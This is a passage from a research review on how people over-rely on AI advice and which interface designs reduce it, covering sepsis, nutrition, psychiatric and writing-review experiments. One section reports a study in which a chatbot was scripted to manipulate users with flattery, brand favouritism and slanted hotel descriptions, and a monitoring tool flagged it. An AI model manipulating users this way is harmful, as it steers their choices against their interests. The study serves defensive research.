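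Part of that increase could come simply from having more options. Someone who picked at random would leave the existing plan half the time with one alternative and two thirds of the time with two. But random picking would also produce a further rise with three or four alternatives, and the researchers found none. They designed the cases so that the existing plan and the alternatives were all reasonable, so the trial shows that a list can make doctors less attached to a plan, but not that it improves their decisions.

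Sepsis is a harder test, because doctors often disagree about the right treatment. In this life-threatening condition, the body damages its own tissues as it responds to an infection. Doctors correct low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressor drugs, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines cannot settle the best balance for every patient. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud as they worked through complex cases with several AI displays. The displays sometimes led the physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, which would not show up in a count of accepted and rejected recommendations.

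The same research group then ran a larger randomised experiment, which Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their model finds 100 similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and estimates each treatment's risk from the share of patients in that group who died in hospital. In records of 6,928 patients, following the model's advice was associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. But this advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, in some kinds of complex case, such as patients for whom very different treatments were plausible.

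The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of them, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician treated one randomly selected case without AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted a plan as optimal if it was rated highest for that patient.

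| | Chose an optimal plan | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single AI recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without AI and those shown options to consider, but chance could explain both differences. The researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the full rating scale, found the same pattern, but the recommendation's advantage was smaller.

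A list of options protected physicians from poor advice no better than a single recommendation did. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the recommended treatment was always among the listed options and always following either kind of advice would have led to equally poor results.

### How the advice changed treatment choices

All three displays influenced what physicians chose. Recommending a single plan raised the share of physicians who picked it from 8% to 27%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Listing options to consider raised the share who picked a listed plan from 16% to 39%, and from 2% to 18% when the listed options were poor. When the AI warned against a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 16% to 4%. Physicians can apparently anchor on a list of options as well as on a single answer.

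The group with one recommendation did well partly because many physicians followed it only partway. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan adjacent if it was one step from the AI's. The share of physicians who chose an adjacent plan rose from 26% to 39% when the recommendation was poor, though this rise was not statistically significant by itself, and fell from 49% to 21% when the recommendation was good.

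One patient, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, had very low blood pressure and a faint crackling in her lungs. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The AI could not have suggested such a plan, because its model did not include them.

Sivaraman and colleagues interpret the pattern as advice adaptation, in which physicians reconsider a case because the AI disagrees with them and then improve on its plan. Some physicians reported doing this. But part of the pattern could also arise if physicians simply moved towards the AI's answer without judging its quality. Their unaided decisions were already close to the good recommendations and further from the poor ones, so moving one step towards the advice would often make a decision match a good recommendation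 but only bring it close to a poor one.

That pull happened to help in this study. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so physicians who moved part of the way toward the advice often chose the optimal plan. For a patient whose best treatment was at the other end of the grid, the same movement would have made the decision worse. Six cases are too few to show how often each situation arises, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

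### Physicians' complaints about the options

After the cases, 158 physicians wrote comments. Six complained that the AI's suggestions contradicted one another, five of whom had seen options to consider. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." In the group shown options to avoid, 23 physicians said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, five of whom had seen a single recommendation.

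The researchers suggest that a single recommendation was easier to understand and left physicians more attention for the patient. This is plausible, but only a few people's comments support it, and usability ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups. Conflicting options may also accurately reflect a case where several treatments are defensible. Four physicians commented that the AI showed there was no right answer, and three of them had seen options to consider. A physician may find the lack of a right answer frustrating and still have learned something true about the case.

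The displays also lacked the central part of Miller's proposal, evidence from the patient's condition for or against each option. They listed treatments and their estimated risks. Across the three groups, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence against giving doctors bare lists of options than against giving them evidence about each option. It also used written cases, chosen for their difficulty, and judged decisions by expert opinion instead of patient outcomes.

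Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future systems show the most direct advice first and let physicians open further options if they want. Benk and Miller tested a similar condition, which combined a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, and the threshold fell about as much as it did with a recommendation alone. A hospital that adopts this arrangement should probably expect physicians to anchor on the first suggestion, and should check how often that suggestion is at least close to a good treatment.

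## Forcing people to think before they accept AI advice

Some designers make the user think before she can see or accept a recommendation, rather than adding alternatives to it. They call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine.

### How forcing is supposed to work

Doctors who reach a wrong diagnosis often knew enough to reach the right one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research that attributes many such errors to bias and poor use of the available information. Medical schools can teach doctors about biases, but *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes this as difficult to teach. Doctors may also have forgotten a lecture by the time they see the patient. A forcing function acts during the decision itself. It may be a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a rule that the doctor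 must explicitly rule out one alternative. According to studies cited by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

The idea rests on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that uses rules of thumb from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues use this theory to account for why explanations have done so little to prevent overreliance on AI. Reading and judging every explanation is hard work, so users form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. Some take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Designers who add explanations assume instead that users will read each one and judge whether it holds up in the case at hand.

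A forcing function should interrupt this habit by giving users a reason, or at least time, to form their own view and compare it with the AI's. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also slows people down, but it requires a matrix and takes hours, while the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested take seconds.

### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. On a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, they should replace the rice. Participants chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten.

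The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It chose the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and suggested replacing another ingredient. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake.

Three of the designs used cognitive forcing. In the "on demand" design, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button, which they could do before answering or not at all. In the "update" design, participants answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the "wait" design, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. All three designs eventually offered the same explanation, an estimate of how much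 each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who each answered 12 scored questions with each of two randomly chosen designs. It excluded 49 others who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, so the results describe only people who were looking at the photographs.

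| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. But people without AI answered 49% of those questions correctly, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The benefit was also smaller for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Correct answers rose from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

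Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with a forcing design. Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing also made people reject some good advice, which nearly cancelled the gains from resisting bad advice. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these rates stayed the same, forcing would add about two correct answers per 100 questions by helping people resist bad advice, but lose four or five by making them reject good advice.

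The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a company choosing among them has no evidence here that a 30-second delay works better than a button, which takes almost no time to press. But a button may not help, since in Kornowicz's experiment on estimating incomes, people who had to press buttons to see a model's evidence were no more accurate than anyone else.

### Who liked forcing and who benefited

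Buçinca and colleagues also report that people did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Their direct comparison of forcing designs with ordinary explanations only partly supports this. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but their trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly.

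The main support for the trade-off is that participants who rated the AI higher on trust and preference tended to do worse when it was wrong. This correlation may reflect differences between people more than between designs, because someone who trusts an AI is likely to follow its mistakes whatever the display looks like.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a prediction that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate this friction, but users of consumer products will usually abandon a system that demands effort. The nutrition experiment can't test this because its participants were paid volunteers who couldn't switch to a more convenient tool.

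Some people enjoy effortful thought more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median into a high group and a low group. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 6% in the low group. Only the rise in the high group was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't.

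The evidence for a wider gap is weaker on the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. Forcing people to think raised the rate of correct choices from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Both gains were statistically significant, but the researchers analysed the groups separately and do not report whether the gains differed from each other.

With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoy it less, who more often made a mistake of their own. Those who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations, while the other group rated both about the same. If this pattern holds elsewhere, complaints about a forcing design may come mostly from the people it helps.

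Other research on the trait is mixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition also gained more from explanations without a recommendation. But Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in the trait when they judged loan applications with AI help. An employer would have little basis for choosing reviewers by a personality questionnaire.

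### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

Bias in recommendations about patients can be much harder to notice than a mistake about a plate of food, which is easy to see once someone looks for it. Each recommendation may seem reasonable, and the unfairness may appear only across many cases.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

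In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that researchers had not explored how forcing strategies might affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) have since done so in an experiment on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations among the 373 participants. The failure was particularly clear among people low in need for cognition.

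That is more serious than a failure on the nutrition task would be, because resisting biased advice is one of the main reasons to have a person review such decisions. The 2022 experiment suggests changing the form of the advice instead. Participants' decisions remained unbiased when the algorithm gave a descriptive flag rather than a recommendation. This approach doesn't depend on each user's willingness to think harder about the advice, but nobody appears to have compared flags and forcing in the same experiment, so it is too early to say that flags work better.

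### A warning with and without a written reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment in which a chatbot tried to manipulate its users. They recruited 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation on social media, with help from the chatbot. At ten fixed points in the two conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use one of five manipulative techniques, such as flattery or favouring a brand. After each attempt, the participant made a choice, and the researchers recorded whether it matched the option the chatbot had steered them towards.

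In one case, the chatbot described one hotel in warm detail and a rival hotel in a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel was more expensive and had lower Google ratings, and participants had links to check both.

Separate software, called AI Watchdog, monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when the software detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected technique and a prompt to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a reply before continuing, which was the forcing function. Two other groups read a briefing about the techniques beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

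| Help against manipulation (30 people per group) | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% |
| Warning that could be dismissed | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. The effect was particularly clear for the hotels, where 50% of people without help chose the worse one, compared with 13% of those who received the dismissible warning.

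Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. Their conclusion that more friction did not yield more defence is fair, but the results don't show that the reply weakened the warning, because the two warning groups did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the reply to about 20 points against it, calculated from the reported averages and spreads. The group that had to reply may also have benefited compared with no help, since the interval for that comparison runs from a reduction of about 18 points to an increase of less than one point. With 30 people per group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

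Following the chatbot was not always a mistake. Choosing the expensive, badly rated hotel clearly was, but when the chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, the suggestion may have been good. Participants followed it in 77% of those choices. They also made choices when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate them, but the researchers don't report how often they followed it then. The results therefore don't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

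This matters because the monitor raised many false alarms. In the group that had to reply, it missed an average of 1.1 of the ten scripted manipulations and gave 3.8 warnings at other points. That comes to nearly 13 interruptions in 28 chatbot messages, almost a third of them at messages with no scripted manipulation. The researchers checked a sample of such messages by hand and found manipulation in only about 2%.

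The dismissible warning also worked without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted manipulative messages, and no form of help significantly increased flagging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor with this kind of influence is a second layer of persuasion that someone with other motives could use to steer people. They recommend independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

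### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Telling people about the AI's errors once, before they start, takes even less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with a made-up medical task. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed a disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendations, then 25 without. The AI consistently gave the wrong answer for one kind of sample.

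The samples without AI advice tested for a lasting effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, the researchers counted errors on the misleading kind of sample in both phases. If people kept misclassifying these samples after the recommendations stopped, they had adopted the AI's bias. A reviewer who has adopted the model's bias is no longer much of a check on it, even if she records her own judgment before seeing its output.

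In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising errors reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice, and the bias they carried into the second phase, more than emphasising accuracy did. The two statements contain the same information, so under Bayes' rule people would give the advice the same weight after reading either. The error wording probably drew their attention to the possibility of error. This result may not be dependable, because Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings. In that work, stating an AI's accuracy in either form made people less likely to accept its advice.

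In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias that people picked up. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but classified every sample without AI. Even with the warning, people who had AI help made more errors on this task than people who worked alone.

People can do this kind of task well without help, as participants did in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. A warning that pushes people back towards their own judgment therefore does them little harm, but it could do more where the model is much better than its reviewers.

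Laux and Ruschemeier worried that providers might meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias with a notice in the manual. These experiments suggest that a notice can do some good, at least over 60 samples in one sitting. They don't show whether it still works after a reviewer has seen it every day for a year.

### Why the results differ

The timing of the forced thinking may explain part of the difference between the nutrition experiment and AI Watchdog. All three nutrition designs let people study the photograph before the AI's answer appeared. Participants who had to reply to the barking dog had already read the chatbot's suggestion, so any thinking they did started from it. They could also reply with anything, so someone could type "ok" and move on without thinking.

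Another likely factor is how easily people can check the advice. Stopping to think helps a reviewer only if they can find the error, and in the nutrition task the missing ingredient was in plain view. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Thinking harder about a single psychiatric patient may not reveal that a recommendation is biased.

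De Jong and colleagues tried to encourage thinking by leaving some of the work to the user. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. When a full explanation makes an error easy to spot, withholding part of it may only make the answer harder to check.

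Fatigue may also matter. The nutrition study took 15 minutes on average, while the chatbot study took 30 to 40 minutes and interrupted people far more often than the actual manipulation required. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models in decisions, mentions alert fatigue among physicians and cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. But both warning groups in the chatbot study received about the same number of alerts, so only the effort of replying could have tired one group more than the other. Researchers could test this by checking whether the benefit of a warning shrinks during a session. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not measure attention or mental load.

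The researchers suggest that having to reply might distract people from examining the chatbot's message. It might also lead to rationalisation, where a person writing about a choice she already favours comes up with reasons for it. People who had to reply followed the chatbot's favoured brand more often than any other group, which fits this second explanation, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically and present the explanation as a guess. If it is right, asking people to write down why they accept a recommendation could strengthen an anchor, and asking for the best reason to reject it might be safer.

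Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. This would save a lot of time, since a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours if it applies to 1,000 files but only 50 minutes if it applies to 100 of them. It would also concentrate forcing where the AI is least reliable. This matters because rough figures from the nutrition experiment suggest that forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. However, the selection would have to rely on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a mistake made with high confidence would reach the reviewer without a pause.

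## Checking assumptions and asking "what if" about AI-written plans

A reviewer who pauses to think may spend the time looking for reasons to accept the AI's recommendation. Intelligence analysts have techniques that focus their thinking on a specific question, and a recent experiment tested two of these questions with people reviewing an AI's work.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted when they interpret the evidence, then question each item. The fraud analyst may be assuming that the warehouse records every delivery. If drivers sometimes unload elsewhere, her case for fraud is much weaker. In what-if analysis, analysts suppose an event they consider unlikely has happened and work out how it could have come about. The CIA's primer presents structured techniques like these as ways to deal with ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind.

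People can learn to question assumptions without becoming more accurate. The British trainees who had learned ACH tested their assumptions far more often than the others, but their probability estimates were no more accurate.

Ghosh, Sarkar, Lindley and Poelitz (2026) adapted the two questions for AI systems that show users their planned steps along with the finished work. A plan lets a reviewer judge the AI's approach without checking every sentence. But the AI also wrote the plan, so the reviewer may accept it as readily as she accepts the finished work.

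### Five drafts, three of them flawed

In July and August 2025, the researchers recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States. Each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, in this order:

| Task | Error planted in the plan |
|---|---|
| A notice about new library services | None |
| A report on user reviews of a productivity app | One step says to emphasise the positives, though many reviews are negative |
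| A persuasive essay for importing prescription drugs | None |
| A summary of a city council meeting for the mayor | No step covers follow-up actions, which the mayor needs |
| A summary of new research on when Anne Frank died | Two unnecessary steps bring in themes and symbolism the readers didn't ask for |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Each draft followed its plan, including the plan's error. The app report, for example, praised the design at length and called the problems "minor friction points", although users had complained repeatedly about lost reminders and unreliable syncing.

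Participants read the task, then saw the plan and then the draft. They rated how ready the work was to use, from 1 to 5, before the questions appeared. After the questions, they rated its readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI, which could earn them a bonus if it was good. Nobody attempted the task before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer could have influenced even the first rating.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One answered questions about assumptions, another answered what-if questions, a third answered both, and the fourth just clicked "Proceed".

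For the assumptions questions, participants had to say what assumptions lay behind at least one step of each plan, and on average they did this for several. For the step that emphasised positives, for example, they could tick that keeping up the team's confidence matters most, tick that a balanced view is more persuasive, or write their own answer.

The what-if questions were the same for every task. Participants first picked the most critical step in the plan, then answered, "What happens if this step fails or changes?" When intelligence analysts do what-if analysis, they instead start from a surprising outcome and look for its causes.

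### What the questions changed

The researchers measured overreliance and underreliance by comparing each person's written feedback with the planted errors. Feedback was accurate if the person identified the error or correctly found none.

| Questions | People | Overreliance | Underreliance | Changed their readiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | In between | Highest | Least often |
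| Assumptions | 45 | Lowest | Lowest | Most often |
| What-if | 50 | Highest | Second highest | Third most often |
| Both | 59 | In between | Second lowest | Second most often |

The assumptions group overrelied on the AI significantly less often than the what-if group. The published test result implies a gap of about 15 to 20 percentage points if the overall rate of overreliance was between 20% and 80%. No other difference in overreliance was statistically significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the group that was asked no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance, but the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups could, on its own, also mean that the what-if questions increased it.

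The test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it treated each person's three judgments of flawed drafts as independent. A further analysis of accuracy took account of differences between people and tasks. It should have helped to settle the matter, but its published results point the opposite way from the rest of the paper:

| Questions | Adjusted accuracy as published | The same figures if reversed |
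|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded this outcome backwards, so the published figures are really error rates. Reversing them puts the four groups in the same order as the unadjusted results, with the assumptions group first and the what-if group last. A coding error would also explain why the analysis appears to show people doing better on the flawed drafts, when the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the analysis as showing fewer mistakes in the assumptions group.

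If the figures are reversed, the assumptions questions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions (p = 0.002), which would be the paper's best evidence for using them. However, the same appendix gives p = 0.33 for this comparison after correcting for multiple comparisons. Correcting for six pairs of groups could raise 0.002 to about 0.01 but not to 0.33, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The experiment therefore supports choosing assumptions questions over what-if questions more firmly than it supports adding assumptions questions to a system that has neither.

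Changes in the readiness ratings are weaker evidence. The assumptions group changed its ratings significantly more often than the what-if group and the group without questions, but by no more than about 13 percentage points. These differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individuals and tasks. The measure also counted changes in either direction, so becoming more satisfied with a flawed draft counted the same as becoming more critical of it.

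The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the questions. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in turn, which should produce equal groups, and they attribute the unequal sizes to dropouts. If that is right, the assumptions group lost about 15 more people than the group without questions. If less careful people were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have found more errors whatever they were asked.

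### Whether people rejected good drafts

There was no sign that listing a plan's assumptions made reviewers distrust good work. All three groups with questions had lower underreliance than the group without them, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is encouraging, since the nutrition experiment left open whether forcing people to think made them reject some good advice. But only two of the five drafts had no planted error, and one of them was a 45-word library notice that gave people little to object to. With two such judgments per person, this experiment could easily have missed a rise of 10 percentage points in underreliance.

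The essay on drug imports also had a flaw. It referred to the data file by name, which a careful editor would remove before sending the essay to a health ministry. Some people who criticised this "error-free" draft may have had good reason to.

### Why assumptions questions might work better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine than what-if questions because each step of a plan already contains some assumptions. To answer a what-if question, a reviewer has to imagine a different plan and trace the consequences through the later steps, which may be too demanding for a quick review.

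Their measurements give this explanation little support. Participants rated the assumptions questions as the least mentally demanding, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with both sets of questions together, not with the what-if questions alone. Overall task load did not differ significantly among the four groups either (p = 0.39), so the assumptions questions at least added no noticeable burden. These were participants' own ratings, and the paper doesn't report how long the questions took.

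It is also unclear whether the two types of question produced different kinds of thinking. The researchers designed the assumptions questions to make people analyse arguments and the what-if questions to make them test hypotheses. But when participants described how the questions had affected them, the assumptions group most often showed signs of testing hypotheses and the what-if group of analysing arguments. The difference was not significant, but the descriptions give no reason to credit one kind of thinking with the better result.

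The wording of the what-if questions may explain this more simply. It directed people to the most important step, but most of the planted errors were elsewhere. Nobody could pick the step that was missing from the council summary, and the unnecessary steps in the Anne Frank plan were hardly critical. Explaining how badly the draft would suffer without a good step might even make the plan look stronger.

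The assumptions questions, by contrast, sometimes nearly revealed the error. In the council task, one answer option for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness," a strong hint that the summary lacked action items. The benefit may therefore have come from such hints as much as from thinking about assumptions.

People who answered both sets of questions came second in accuracy, but did not differ significantly from the assumptions group. Both groups saw the same hints, so the hint explanation remains possible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts in a row divide people's attention. The what-if questions also came last, just before the feedback, and may have drawn attention away from a problem that people had noticed earlier. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

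Researchers could test the role of hints by asking one group to name the assumptions behind each step without suggested answers, while giving another group the existing options. They could also write what-if questions about a particular step, so that both techniques direct people to the same part of the plan.

This experiment makes it less likely that just any extra effort or delay makes people more careful. If it did, the what-if questions should have helped too, but the group that got them had the highest overreliance. What reviewers have to think about seems to matter more than whether they have to stop. The chatbot experiment in the previous section fits this, since requiring a written reply to a warning brought no clear benefit.

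### What people found helpful

People who answered both sets of questions rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered only one set rated theirs. The ratings for what-if questions and assumptions questions did not differ significantly, so the results don't quite support the claim in the paper's summary that participants found the what-if questions most helpful.

The combination of both sets of questions shows most clearly that users' ratings can differ from a design's actual benefit. It received the best ratings but did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. A company that chose a design by surveying its users would probably have picked the combination and gained nothing measurable from the second set of questions. Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. In the nutrition experiment, people gave forcing designs poorer ratings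 for complexity, although those designs reduced overreliance.

People were also poor judges of their own thinking. Those who had only clicked "Proceed" rated their own critical thinking about the AI's work slightly lower than the others rated theirs, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while reviewing drafts with the assumptions questions, with the what-if questions and with no questions. Six preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. Seven said the assumptions questions best supported critical thinking, and five said the what-if questions did.

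The interviews show how either kind of question can change a review. Only four of the 12 participants began with the plan, while five went straight to the draft and three used the plan just for reference. The questions led people to read steps they had skipped and to return to the source documents. One participant had skimmed the app report without knowing where to start checking it. When they looked for assumptions, they saw that the AI was relying on information that the reviews didn't contain. Another participant noticed that a plan favoured one group's point of view, although the task had not called for this.

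Others found the questions a nuisance. One said a what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another called the assumptions questions "more annoying than helpful". The interviews used only one flawed draft, which participants reviewed three times, so their comments are better evidence of how people used the questions than of how many errors the questions would expose.

### Use outside the experiment

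The paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work for a company that makes AI products. Participants answered the questions for about an hour and could earn a bonus for careful feedback. An employee who sees the same form every day might soon tick the first option without reading the plan.

All the tasks involved writing, where reviewers often disagree about what counts as an error. Ghosh and colleagues think assumptions questions could also expose misunderstandings in plans for programming or data analysis, and that what-if questions may be more useful later in such work, when someone checks how a program handles unusual cases. They have not yet tested either idea.

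A working system would also need a source for the suggested assumptions. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions. The researchers had told it to put errors in the plans, so these weren't mistakes it had overlooked. If a model leaves out a step because it has misunderstood the task, its list of assumptions may repeat the mistake, and so may a matrix it fills in. Using a different model or leaving a blank space for the reviewer's own answer might avoid this, but the experiment didn't compare these options.

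## Judging a case before seeing the model's answer

In the experiment on AI-written plans, participants saw the AI's work before they had formed their own view. An organisation could reverse this by using judge-first order, in which a reviewer records her judgment before she sees the model's output, then decides whether to revise her judgment. One of the forcing designs in the nutrition experiment used this order.

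The main argument for judging first is that it gives the reviewer an independent judgment to compare with the model's. Suppose she answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 files, the model is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 files: 18 where only the model is right and 8 where only she is. Those 26 files contain 8 of the model's 10 mistakes, so she knows which files to recheck. If she had seen the model's answers first and shifted her own towards them, some of those disagreements would not have appeared.

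But a disagreement doesn't tell her which answer is right. If she keeps her own answer in all 26 files, she makes 20 errors. If she always switches, she makes 10, the same as the model alone. She could get down to 2 only by working out which answer is right every time. Judging first can therefore fail because she still switches to the model's answer when it is wrong, or because she keeps her own wrong answer when the model's is right.

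Recording the first judgment also lets an organisation measure the model's influence. By comparing first and final judgments, it can calculate the weight of advice (how far people moved toward the model's answer) and count how often people abandoned a correct judgment or corrected a mistake after seeing that answer.

### Pathologists who estimated tumour cells twice

*Stuck on Suggestions* used this kind of record to measure a model's influence on 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

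The software was trained on one set of breast cancer images, and the researchers also tested it on two other sets. About half of its estimates were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors, such as a hospital might see when it uses a model on images unlike its training data.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
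| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Mean weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Estimates were significantly more accurate with the AI. Laboratories also use the percentage to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing, because some tests need at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA, miss a mutation and give doctors a misleading result. The researchers therefore also measured whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%.

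On that measure, participants switched to the AI's side of the line in 67 of 560 judgments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Chance could easily produce a split like that, but it shows how a model can reduce the average error of estimates without improving the decisions based on them. For example, if the true figure is 20%, moving an estimate from 5% to 26% brings it closer to the truth but puts it on the wrong side of the line.

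The 38 overturned judgments are about 7% of all 560, which the researchers call the rate of automation bias. This rate understates how often people gave in when the AI could have misled them, because in many of the 560 judgments the AI was right or the person's first judgment was already wrong.

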